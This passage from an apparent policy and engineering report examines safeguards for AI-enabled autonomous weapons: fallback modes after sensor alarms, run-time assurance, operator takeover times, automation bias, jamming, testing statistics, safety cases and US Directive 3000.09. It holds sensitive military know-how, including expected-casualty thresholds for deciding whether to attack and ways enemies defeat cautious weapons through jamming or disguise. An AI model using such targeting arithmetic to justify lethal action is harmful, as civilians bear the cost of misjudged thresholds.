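| Switch to a simpler verified mode | A mode that doesn't rely on the suspect data | People whom the simpler mode can't tell from targets |
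| Continue the attack | Nothing extra | Anyone the weapon has mistaken for a target |

Designers can use these responses in sequence. A drone might hold fire for 30 seconds, ask an operator, and break off the attack if nobody answers. The last step matters most, because a drone that attacks when nobody answers will attack whenever its link to the operator fails.

### A drone, a missile and a ship

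A loitering drone has the most options. If it has 20 minutes of battery left and needs 8 to fly home, it can spend 12 minutes circling and looking at the object from other angles. The main drawback is military, since a real tank may fire or drive away in that time. Breaking off the attack is difficult, because a drone that has lost satellite navigation may not find its way back, and its own troops won't want it to land beside them with a live warhead.

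A missile travelling at 250 metres per second is 750 metres away three seconds before impact, and it has few options left. If it can accelerate sideways at 50 m/s², about five times gravity, it can shift its point of impact by ½ × 50 × t² metres in t seconds, which is 225 metres with three seconds left but only 25 metres with one. After a late alarm, it could therefore move the explosion across a street but not out of a village. Turning also helps only if the new point of impact is emptier, and the software may be unable to determine that if its map or camera is suspect. Disarming the warhead would reduce the harm, but the missile would still hit something at high speed. Because these options are so limited, most of the checking has to happen before the dive.

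For a ship, holding fire can be more dangerous than shooting. Suppose an anti-ship missile appears 15 kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres per second. The ship's interceptor flies at 900 metres per second and has to hit the missile at least 3 kilometres out. The missile reaches that point after 40 seconds and the interceptor needs about 3, so the ship must fire within roughly 36 seconds. It can use that time to check the target, but if it waits that long, it loses the chance of a second shot. The British inquiry into the Tornado shooting thought that even a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft. After 36 seconds, however, more checking may get the crew killed. The Cipher Brief, a national security news outlet, similarly argues that requiring human approval for every shot in a mass drone attack can cause more civilian and military deaths than letting a supervised system fire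 on its own.

No single rule works for the drone, the ship and the missile. Holding fire after every alarm suits the drone but could lead to the ship being sunk. Continuing might save the ship, but the drone would then attack tractors that its own detector had flagged. Asking an operator would not work for the missile.

### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aircraft engineers have a well-developed method, called run-time assurance, for switching to a simpler mode. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the three parts of Simplex, a standard design. A high-performance controller normally runs the system but has no guarantee of safety. A simple safe controller can handle dangerous situations, and a monitor selects which of the two runs the system.

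The high-performance controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

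The monitor has to act before the system reaches its limit. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop. A car that brakes at a m/s² from a distance of d metres can stop in time only if its speed v satisfies:

v² ≤ 2 × a × d

If a car can brake at 8 m/s² and a wall is 25 metres away, its highest safe speed is 20 metres per second. The monitor can let the driver control the car below that speed and brake when the car reaches it. This check doesn't depend on how the driver or a neural network makes decisions, so engineers don't have to repeat it each time they retrain the network.

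Newer versions take over gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on a modified F-16 in September 2024:

command to the aircraft = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup manoeuvre

Here λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is well within its limits and rises to 1 at the edge. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. Pilots tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and position, and the system passed all 14 test points. The measured g-force did briefly exceed its limit by a fraction of a g. A human flew the aircraft throughout, so the tests are only indirect evidence of how well the system would restrain an AI pilot.

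### What carries over to target recognition

A simple program can measure altitude and compare it with a limit. It can't measure whether something is a tank.

The closest work on perception concerns obstacles in front of self-driving cars. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) pairs a learned system with a simple lidar program that is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, for example, the guarantee at 50 metres would cover anything at least 0.7 metres tall. The guarantee does not extend to identifying the obstacle.

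In an earlier version, the safety program could override the learned system only by stopping the car. In Bansal and colleagues' version, the learned system gets one chance to propose a new action within the safety limits, and if it doesn't, the safety program imposes a safe action. Their proof assumes that a safe action is always available. A circling drone roughly meets that condition because it can refrain from attacking, but a ship under attack doesn't, because both firing and holding fire can kill people.

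A verified program on a weapon could still enforce limits that do not depend on the recogniser. If the only permitted targets are tanks more than 6 metres long, the program could block an attack on a 4-metre car even if the recogniser labelled it a tank. It would not block an attack on a bus mislabelled in the same way, so passing the length check does not show that an object is military.

These limits depend on sensors too. Suppose a drone may attack only inside a square 4 kilometres wide. After ten minutes without satellite signals, the position estimate from the inertial sensors in the earlier navigation example could be wrong by 1.8 kilometres. To be sure of staying inside the square, the drone would have to keep its estimated position at least 1.8 kilometres from every edge, which leaves a square 400 metres wide.

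A simple mode can also fail because its specification is wrong, and checking that the program follows the specification won't reveal the error. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, for example, were too broad.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that a learned controller should keep its authority only while the assumptions behind its safety hold. For target recognition, an OOD detector would have to check one of the main assumptions, that the input resembles the training data. The comparison with aircraft is weakest here, because an altimeter is a much better monitor than a detector that accepts half or more of the hardest unfamiliar objects. When the detector misses such an object, it raises no alarm and the backup controller does not take over.

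### How long does a person need to take over?

The best evidence on handing control to a human comes from cars that drive themselves but sometimes ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases. The average takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 cases reported from four vehicle manufacturers, the mean was 1.14 seconds.

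Liang and colleagues note that a sizeable minority of drivers need much longer than average to respond, so a warning time based on the average will be too short for them. But drivers may mistake very early warnings for false alarms. The researchers suggest predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer.

Some cars give drivers far too little warning to take over. In road tests of two vehicles, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* found that takeover requests came on average only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the car left its lane. The simulated car in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* gave drivers 30 seconds and then came to a standstill, but a missile can't stop and wait for its operator.

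Takeover times for cars are probably shorter than those for weapons. Liang and colleagues measure the time until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. A weapon's operator has to look at an image, work out where it is and judge whether the object is military before acting. Even in 2.72 seconds, the missile in the earlier example would travel 680 metres.

### Automation bias and false alarms

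More time does not guarantee a good decision, because people may accept bad advice from a machine or reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

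In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as skill at the task, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, but these figures are doubtful because they count anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice. The 516 cadet trials are close to the number expected for all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the count probably includes many people who had already answered correctly.

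The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is encouraging, but we can't be confident that military training explains it. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years after the public did, and faced no consequences for wrong answers. The experiment also left out cases in which a machine raises no alarm and the operator therefore does nothing, which are very important for OOD detection.

Operators can also be wrong to overrule a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

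People can learn to ignore alarms when many of them are false, although the evidence is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers responded less to warning systems that raised more false alarms, and others in which the false alarm rate made little difference. In the paper's second experiment, participants ignored the warnings whether they were fairly reliable or not. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* says that a false alert can damage a system's credibility and make people less likely to respond to the next one.

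The opposite problem is that caution wears off. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), people took three simulated drives in an automated car, which failed during the third. Their trust dropped at once but recovered fully over time. They watched the system more closely when the failure began and relaxed as soon as it ended.

### One operator, several weapons and a jammed link

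The number of alarms limits how many weapons one person can supervise. Suppose each drone raises an alarm every five minutes on average, at random times, and the operator needs 30 seconds to deal with one. If b is the share of the operator's time that alarms take up, the average wait before the operator turns to a new alarm is:

wait = b × 30 / (2 × (1 − b))

With six drones, the operator is busy 60% of the time and an alarm waits 22.5 seconds on average. With eight drones, the average wait is a minute. With ten, the operator has no spare time and the queue keeps growing. An operator who notices the queue will be tempted to decide faster, which probably means accepting whatever the machine suggests.

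Jamming adds to the delay. If each message has a 50% chance of getting through, the drone's alarm and the operator's reply will both arrive in only one attempt in four. After six attempts, about 18% of alarms still have no reply. A weak link may also carry a short text alarm but no clear video, so the operator would have little to judge by. The ICRC (2023), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, published an article on loitering munitions warning that operators may not understand the situation well enough to doubt the targets a machine suggests.

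Operator approval is a poor fallback when an enemy is jamming, which is also when alarms are most likely. In a scenario published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, jamming cuts armed drones off from their operators and the drones revert to preprogrammed tasks. A commander who allows this has to decide before launch which tasks a drone may continue alone and whether those tasks include attacking.

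### Can an enemy neutralise a cautious weapon?

An enemy can stop a cautious weapon from attacking by jamming it as well as by disguising tanks. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, independent researcher Burak Oktenli considers the objection that enemies will jam a weapon continuously to create an area it can't attack, if they know it loses permission to attack when its data degrade. He replies that letting the weapon attack anyway doesn't defeat the jamming, and only allows it to fire despite the uncertainty.

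That is a good argument against ignoring alarms, but if weapons heed them, a jammer may still protect a real missile launcher for as long as it works. Oktenli's more useful proposal is to withdraw only the permissions that depend on the bad data. A drone that is no longer allowed to attack could still track the launcher and report its position, so a weapon with other sensors could attack it. US policy already calls for a weapon to end an engagement or seek operator input if it cannot stay within its set limits.

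The weapon also needs a rule for regaining permission to attack. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish "latched" systems, which stay in backup mode until they meet a release condition, from "unlatched" ones, which return to normal as soon as conditions look safe. An unlatched weapon is vulnerable to short pulses of jamming, because it could regain permission in every gap. Oktenli therefore recommends that a weapon lose permission immediately and regain it only after sustained good data, confirmation from an independent source or new input from an operator. If its target track or software changed in the meantime, the old permission would lapse.

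Suppose a detector misses 20% of bad images. A weapon that needs one apparently good image will get one after five bad images on average. If it needs ten in a row and the detector's errors are independent, the chance that any given ten bad images all pass is about one in ten million. But consecutive images are usually almost identical, so the protection is much weaker than that. A second kind of sensor may be worth more than a longer wait.

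Slow recovery would endanger the ship. If a pulse of jamming disabled its defences for 30 seconds, an enemy could time a missile to arrive then. Oktenli accepts that recovery rules must differ between missions.

The same is true of the decision to attack. Let p be the probability that the object is a real target, H the harm of attacking it if it isn't, and V the harm of sparing it if it is. Attacking does less expected harm than holding fire when:

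p > H / (H + V)

For a drone that may have found either a bus with 40 passengers or a tank whose escape would lead to one death on average, the threshold is 40/41, or 98%. For a ship with 300 people at risk, the threshold is 2/302, or 0.7%, if the object might be a friendly jet with a crew of two, and 50% if it might be an airliner carrying 300 people. Even a threshold of 0.7% would rule out firing at most aircraft when friendly flights vastly outnumber enemy missiles, as they did in Iraq in 2003, because most aircraft would then have a far lower probability of being a missile.

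Counting expected deaths leaves out legal duties, including the duty to cancel some attacks. It also requires a reliable p, and after an alarm p may be unreliable. The calculation can still help if the designers use a range for p, such as 20% to 90%. At any value in that range, the drone should hold fire, and the ship should fire if the only alternative is a two-seat jet. If the alternative is an airliner, the right choice depends on where p falls in the range, so the ship should use its remaining seconds to get better data.

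### Who should set the threshold, and who should see it?

Developers know how often a detector raises false alarms in tests, but they don't know how many civilians will be in a particular town. A mission's commander is more likely to know that but may not know how a given setting changes the error rates. The operator has the newest information but the least time. Oktenli wants legal and operational reviewers to examine, before the weapon enters service, the conditions under which it may attack or regain permission to attack. He doesn't expect commanders to manage every sensor threshold.

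A sensible division of responsibility would have developers measure the error rates at several settings, reviewers approve a range of settings for each type of mission, and the commander choose a setting within that range. An operator could make the weapon more cautious at any time but would need the commander's agreement to make it less cautious. This would slow some justified attacks, but it would also make it harder for a tired operator to silence a detector that keeps raising alarms. A record of each change would show who had accepted the extra risk. A ship's crew would need its settings agreed before an attack, since it wouldn't have time to ask during one.

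Showing the operator more information doesn't always help. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, people searched images with the help of a detection program. When the program was right 33% or 66% of the time, people who were shown more about how it worked raised more false alarms themselves. When it was right 83% of the time, the extra information made no difference.

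Labels can also mislead. In the study by Kahn and colleagues, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The "tested" adviser was no more accurate, because the experimenters had randomised whether the advice was correct. A bare number such as "threshold 0.95" could likewise give an operator unwarranted confidence in the detector.

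The operator needs to know that the threshold has changed, because an absence of alarms is less reassuring when the detector is less sensitive. The reason for an alarm is probably more useful than the score behind it, since the operator would turn to another sensor if the lens were dirty but look more closely if the vehicle were unfamiliar. Designers would have to test a display of this information with operators supervising several weapons at once, because one that works well for a single alarm may be unreadable when six arrive together.

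## How can tests show that the safeguards work?

Testers can learn little about rare failures from a high average score on a test set. Suppose a recogniser labels 9,900 of 10,000 test images correctly, a score of 99%. Its 100 errors could include all 20 of the set's images of ambulances at dusk, each labelled as a military truck. A force operating near a hospital could encounter that failure every evening, even though it is rare in the test set.

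Hodge, Paterson and Habli warn in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that a system that is right 99% of the time can still be unsafe, because the other 1% can cause serious hazards. In a 2022 US Naval Postgraduate School report, *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins add that performance in real use is "necessarily lower" than test estimates, because any dataset is finite. *Necessarily* is too strong, since a weapon tested in fog may perform better in sunshine. But they are right that users need to know how far performance can fall, whether an enemy can cause the fall and how soon the data will be out of date.

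Nobody can test every situation. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the possible combinations of weather, terrain, clutter and enemy action in the billions to trillions. Even ten factors with five settings each give about 9.8 million combinations (5¹⁰), which would take more than 18 years to test at one minute each. Planners can cover every pair of settings in a few dozen tests, but those tests may still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a low sun, a wet road and a white van.

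### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,750 in total.

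Used in reverse, the rule gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, so 30 perfect test firings show only that the weapon fails less than about 10% of the time. The approximation is poor for very small numbers of trials, but the exact formula still works. It shows that a drone that hit the vehicle in all three attempts of Ukraine's test could, at the same confidence, still miss up to 63% of the time.

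The result holds only for conditions like those in the test. If 150 of the 3,000 trials took place in fog, the failure rate in fog could still be as high as 2%. The trials must also be independent. A two-minute video of one tank contains 3,000 frames at 25 frames a second, but it is closer to one trial than to 3,000.

In tests of an OOD detector, the number of kinds of object may matter more than the number of images. Flagging 300 pictures of one combine harvester shows only that the detector can flag that harvester. A detector that flags 30 different kinds of unfamiliar vehicle could still miss as many as one kind in ten. Even that limit assumes that the 30 are a fair sample of what the weapon will encounter, which nobody can guarantee before a war.

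### Removing sensors and holding out objects

Testers can check redundancy and sensor fusion by deliberately corrupting the sensor data. The Department of Defense recommends tests with unexpected inputs, sensor failures and hostile manipulation. It also recommends an interface through which testers can alter sensor readings and inject software faults. For a drone with a camera and an infrared sensor, testers could switch off each sensor in turn, then blur its images, delay its data or tilt it by a degree. Partial faults deserve at least as many trials as complete failures because they are harder to notice.

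Testers also have to disturb both sensors at once. Covering the camera and the infrared sensor with dust in separate tests won't show what happens when one dust cloud covers both. It is also useful to compare the system with a version built for a single sensor, because some fused systems do worse than that version after losing a sensor.

Developers should test an OOD detector on objects that they kept out of training. With ten types of military vehicle, they can hold out each of the 45 possible pairs in turn and retrain the model each time. The worst result matters as well as the average, because a detector may detect buses easily but often miss excavators. Developers can also hold out places, by training on images from four test ranges and testing on a fifth. The detector should not raise an alarm for a familiar tank at the fifth range if the classifier still labels it correctly.

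These experiments test the method more than the finished weapon, because developers will probably train the weapon on all ten types. The final detector needs to be tested on a separate collection of objects that the developers have never seen. Hodge and colleagues call for independent testers to verify a model before deployment, and for developers to keep the verification data out of training. Independent testing is especially important here because a team that knows which tractors are in the test can easily tune the detector to them, even unintentionally.

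Independent testers should also act as opponents. They could have a working weapon, paint and netting, and a week to find a disguise that the detector accepts. The time they take is a useful measurement, though a real enemy may have more time or better ideas. The Department of Defense notes that adversarial tests depend on assumptions about the enemy that may be wrong.

Testers can use software to vary the light, fog and sensor noise in a simulation and search for conditions in which a small change sharply alters the weapon's output. They can then reproduce those conditions at a range instead of using most of their live trials on easy cases.

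### From the alarm to the fallback

A detector's catch rate overstates the protection it gives if later steps fail. Suppose a weapon's recogniser would mistake 100 unfamiliar vehicles for targets. The detector flags 80 of them, 90% of those alarms (72) come early enough to act on, and the fallback works in 95% of those 72 cases. This prevents about 68 attacks, but the weapon still attacks the other 32 vehicles, although the detector missed only 20.

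Testers therefore have to start with the object in front of the sensor and measure what the weapon finally does. They also need to measure the slowest response time, because an average can obscure occasional long delays. A detector that usually takes 50 milliseconds but occasionally takes two seconds could let the missile from the earlier example travel 500 metres before the alarm. According to Hodge and colleagues, very few research papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer report the worst case.

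The fallback needs testing in the conditions that would trigger it. A drone that flies home perfectly in a test when an engineer presses a button to raise the alarm may get lost if jamming is the cause.

Where an operator supervises the weapon, the Department of Defense recommends testing whether the system alerts the operator and whether the operator responds effectively. These tests should include long periods without alarms, because an operator who expects an alarm every minute is probably more alert than one at the end of a quiet shift.

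Detailed logs help testers avoid counting lucky outcomes as successes. A drone might hold fire because it lost sight of the vehicle rather than because its detector recognised anything unusual. The Department of Defense recommends recording sensor readings, how the software represented its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. These records can also help testers tell a coding error from a faulty sensor or a lack of training data.

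### Simulation and physical test ranges

Cummings argues that militaries that test AI weapons only in simulation may never discover some of the weapons' failures. Her main evidence is that the two most common types of self-driving crash in California surprised the designers and appeared only on real roads. A simulator can reproduce only the effects its builders included. If shadows cause phantom braking, for example, a simulator that draws shadows too simply may never trigger the braking.

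She wants governments to invest in physical test ranges and share the cost with companies. She also calls for the United Nations, NATO and interested countries to develop specific test protocols with access to such ranges. One of her reasons is that weapons often move too fast for a person to oversee each action, so people must do more of their checking before the weapon enters service.

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between a system's simulated and real performance. DSIAC gives the example of a drone that moves from a dense city to a coast, where its sensors record a very different scene. Military systems face more unknowns than warehouse robots, because the light varies, the flight model may be slightly wrong and nobody can model an enemy precisely, even with more computing power.

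But some live tests would be too dangerous, and others need more equipment than any test range has. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, says a simulator made adequate tests of the F-35 fighter possible because it could present dense enemy defences that testers could not recreate in open air. The office had championed the simulator, so it is not a neutral judge. The F-35 also has a pilot, so the case is better evidence that simulators can reproduce enemy defences than that they can reproduce the sensor data a learned recogniser receives.

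Simulation also allows far more trials. According to the Department of Defense, fast simulations can test an autonomous system in trillions of scenarios. This advantage shrinks if the weapon's software runs properly only at normal speed. If each engagement lasts five minutes, one computer would then complete about 105,000 trials a year.

The department partly agrees with Cummings, since it also treats simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against relying on it too heavily. It is harder to decide how to divide the money between the two. Many live trials of a recogniser do not require a warhead or even the weapon itself, because a reusable aircraft can carry the same sensor and software past real vehicles. At five minutes per pass, 3,000 passes would take 250 flying hours, which is expensive but much cheaper than firing 3,000 munitions.

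Testers can then use live results to check the simulator. Suppose it predicts that the weapon will fail in 2% of foggy engagements, and the weapon fails in 5 of 50 live trials. If the prediction were right, five or more failures would occur only about 1 time in 300, so the simulator is almost certainly too optimistic. Even a result of no failures in 50 trials would be compatible with any failure rate up to about 6%.

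Testers can also mix real and simulated elements. For example, a real drone could fly over an empty range while software inserts a simulated bus into its camera image. This protects people, but the inserted bus may look slightly artificial, and an OOD detector might react only to that. Testers would still need to run some trials with a real bus.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It divides a main claim into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. The Department of Defense recommends the same approach under the name "assurance case". It also advises developers to list and answer possible "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false.

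For a hypothetical drone, the main claim could be that it will attack fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it examines, in daylight and in one district. Developers could support this with two smaller claims:

- the recogniser mistakes at most 1 civilian vehicle in 100 for a target
- the detector and fallback together stop at least 9 in 10 of those mistakes.

Multiplying 1/100 by 1/10 gives 1/1,000. A possible defeater is that all the civilian vehicles in the tests came from another country.

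Dividing the claim does not necessarily reduce the amount of testing. To show with 95% confidence that the safeguards stop at least 90% of mistakes, they must stop 29 in a row. If the recogniser makes one mistake per 100 vehicles, testers need about 2,900 vehicles to collect 29 mistakes. They can speed this up by choosing vehicles they know the recogniser gets wrong, but those mistakes may be easier or harder for the safeguards to catch than natural ones.

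A safety case makes gaps like this visible, which is its main advantage over a collection of test results. It can also make weak evidence look convincing, particularly when the developer writes it and no independent reviewer challenges it. In 2022, Kroll and Berzins described assurance cases for AI as ad hoc. The Department of Defense now points developers to AMLAS, a step-by-step method for systems that include machine learning, but acknowledges that it is still hard to judge how much confidence a whole case deserves.

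### What OOD detection can contribute to a safety case

Hodge and colleagues argue that OOD detection can supply evidence throughout a system's life. The table summarises its uses, with hypothetical examples for a weapon.

| Stage | Use of OOD methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Define the limits of use and set measurable requirements for the detector | Flag 90% of a list of civilian vehicles, with at most 2% false alarms |
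| Data collection | Find gaps, wrong labels and differences between training and test data | The training set has no tanks in snow |
| Training and verification | Find situations in which the model is weak, and help decide whether it is ready | The model is unreliable when it views trucks from directly above |
| Operation | Detect single odd inputs and gradual changes | Alarms increase as trees lose their leaves |

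They use road signs to distinguish several reasons a model might fail. A car built for Europe might encounter a Chinese sign, which is outside its operating envelope. A rare European sign is inside the envelope, but the training data may contain too few pictures of it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings its developers chose. Depending on the cause, developers may need to restrict where the car drives, collect more pictures or retrain the model.

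The review also describes many gaps in the research. Most studies measure how unfamiliar data affect a model, but not how the model's errors then affect the whole machine. Researchers lack standard datasets and baselines outside image analysis, have few examples of rare but dangerous cases, and have no agreed standard for choosing and combining performance measures.

According to the review, an ideal detector would also ignore differences that don't matter for the task. In one example, a robot learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work normally under a black ceiling, but many neural networks become uncertain there.

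The review surveys published methods, mostly for civilian cars and robots, and reports no new experiments. It is a good guide to where a detector could fit into a safety case, but much weaker evidence that any particular detector is good enough. Hodge and colleagues write that researchers have done only limited work on verifying these methods for safety-critical uses.

### Monitoring and retesting after fielding

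Testing has to continue once a weapon is in service. The Department of Defense explains that complete testing beforehand is often impossible and that many failures with severe consequences are very rare. It recommends continuous monitoring, regular trials in realistic conditions, and "red teams" that try to make the fielded system fail.

The alarm rate can show that conditions have changed even when nobody knows the correct labels. Suppose a detector normally flags 5% of images and then flags 9% of 1,000 independent images. The increase is almost six standard deviations, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. This gives the force a good reason to inspect a sample of the images, since the alarm rate alone doesn't show whether the classifier is making more mistakes.

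Monitoring is harder for weapons than for cars, because a munition destroys its records on impact, and jamming may stop it from transmitting them first. If analysts see data only from drones that return, they will miss many attacks and many flights in the worst jamming. Forces could reduce this bias by having each munition send a few key images and its alarm record before it attacks, when the link allows it.

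Each time a model is retrained, some of the earlier test evidence may no longer apply. An update that raises accuracy from 95% to 96% might correct 2.5% of the answers but introduce new mistakes in another 1.5%, and those new mistakes could all involve ambulances. Strictly, the count of failure-free trials therefore restarts at zero with each update. A developer who retrains every two weeks would need more than 200 trials a day to complete 3,000 for each version.

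The Department of Defense suggests isolating safety-critical code so that changes elsewhere require less testing. This works for a program that keeps a drone inside its permitted area, but it helps much less with a neural network, because retraining can change the network's response to any image. After retraining, a practical minimum is to rerun every past failure, test the new classifier and its detector together, set the alarm threshold again and add fresh live trials, since developers who repeatedly adjust a model to pass the same test will eventually fit it to that test.

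Incident reports can supply cases that testers did not think of. Cummings writes that shared accident reports were key to solving problems when airlines introduced more automation in the 1990s, but that self-driving companies do not share what they learn. For a weapon, a useful report would include the sensor data, software version, detector threshold, any alarms and what the weapon did. Reports should also cover near misses and cases in which the detector raised no alarm.

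Armies have good reason to keep test reports secret, because a report showing which disguises fooled a weapon would help an enemy. They could still share full reports with independent military investigators and with allies that use the same weapon, and publish less detailed summaries. Reports also have to reach the people who train operators, and the Army's test results on Patriot did not.

### US guidance and testing capacity

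The September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems is the most detailed US guidance described here. It covers a system's full life, including tests after fielding, but it is only advisory. The Department of Defense does not claim that the guidebook's methods guarantee success, and it notes that current policy does not always support continuous testing.

An earlier volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, appeared in February 2025. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the Institute for Defense Analyses (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), lists synthetic data and how much testers can see of a model's workings among the guidebook's topics. In June 2025, Jordan and Sparrow were already inviting people to help with a second version. The department's testing office describes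 the tools for assessing AI as "still emerging" on its web page about AI-enabled systems.

Applying the guidebook's methods requires statisticians, simulation specialists, red teams and staff who monitor weapons for years after delivery. Cummings wrote in February 2026 that the US government had significantly reduced its AI testing workforce. Her statement is a warning sign, but it does not show how much capacity was lost because she gives no numbers and does not name the offices affected.

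Automation could make up for some losses. The Department of Defense, for example, expects run-time assurance to reduce the need for large test teams, since software can stop a dangerous trial and record what happened. But software cannot easily replace an independent tester who suspects that the developers have never shown their drone a particular object, such as a combine harvester, and tests the drone with one.

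## Which national rules and technical standards require these safeguards?

US policy requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, which must be designed to stop or consult an operator when they cannot stay within set limits. It does not require redundant sensors, sensor fusion or out-of-distribution detection. The British, NATO and Japanese rules for military AI also rely mostly on general duties such as reliability. Civil rules for aircraft and cars come closer to requiring the three safeguards, but they do not apply to weapons.

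### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It is an internal order, not a law passed by Congress. It binds the armed forces and the rest of the department, but weapon makers only through their contracts.

The directive's definition of failure is broad enough to include data-driven failures. It covers any loss of intended function, and the causes it lists include jamming, decoys, spoofing (feeding a sensor forged signals) and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". An attack on a combine harvester unfamiliar to the weapon's software would therefore count as a failure even if every part of the weapon worked.

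Developers must check hardware and software rigorously and test the weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must also complete each engagement within time, area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

This is the closest the directive comes to prescribing a fallback, but it applies only when the weapon cannot keep to its limits. It does not cover a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank at a permitted time and inside the permitted area, because the drone is still within those limits.

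The directive's main text does not name any of the three safeguards. One clause requires AI that is "resilient in real-world settings" and resists hostile attacks and spoofing. A developer could comply by using sensor fusion or just better training data. Another clause covers distribution shift without using the term. Before a weapon enters service, senior officials must verify that somebody is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data inputs and the weapon's use that could contribute to failures. Analysts who review recordings once a month might satisfy that clause, even if the weapon had no detector of its own and could not abort an attack.

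The directive also cites Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's general method for system safety, which ranks the ways to reduce a hazard. Designers should first try to remove the hazard through the design, then add engineered safety features, then warning devices, and rely on procedures and training last. An OOD detector that blocks an attack would presumably be an engineered feature, while one that only alerts the operator would be a lower-ranked warning device. A safety engineer could use this ranking to argue for automatic blocking, though the standard does not require it.

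### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The original version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons would work as anticipated. Since 2023, it has required them to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, calls this "a softer requirement" in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

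The new wording is softer, but no test could deliver what the old wording promised. The bigger weakness is that the directive sets neither a failure rate nor a confidence level. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 1,600 failure-free trials for 80% confidence, 3,000 for 95% and 4,600 for 99%. Any of these could count as "sufficient", and managers whose project is behind schedule have a reason to choose 1,600.

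The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and Scharre expects this to help settle how safe a weapon has to be. But the directive does not state these thresholds. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and it rules out reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. Ruling that out is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires is useless, but the directive does not specify what level of risk is acceptable.

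Some of the 2023 changes made the policy stricter. The 2012 version limited only how long an engagement could take, while the new one also limits the area and sets other conditions. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field an autonomous weapon without limits on time or geography.

Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets an operator has selected. In 2012 the U.S. Department of Defense required that such weapons on uncrewed vehicles not start choosing their own targets when communications fail, but a later version of the policy dropped this rule. The change may make little practical difference, because a drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed would have an autonomous mode and so would normally need senior approval under either version. But the 2012 version explicitly required designers to avoid this dangerous fallback.

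Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, described the 2023 revision as "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. That criticism has some merit for data-driven failures, mainly because the directive sets no numerical requirements and, to a lesser extent, because it names no components.

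### Who has to approve a weapon?

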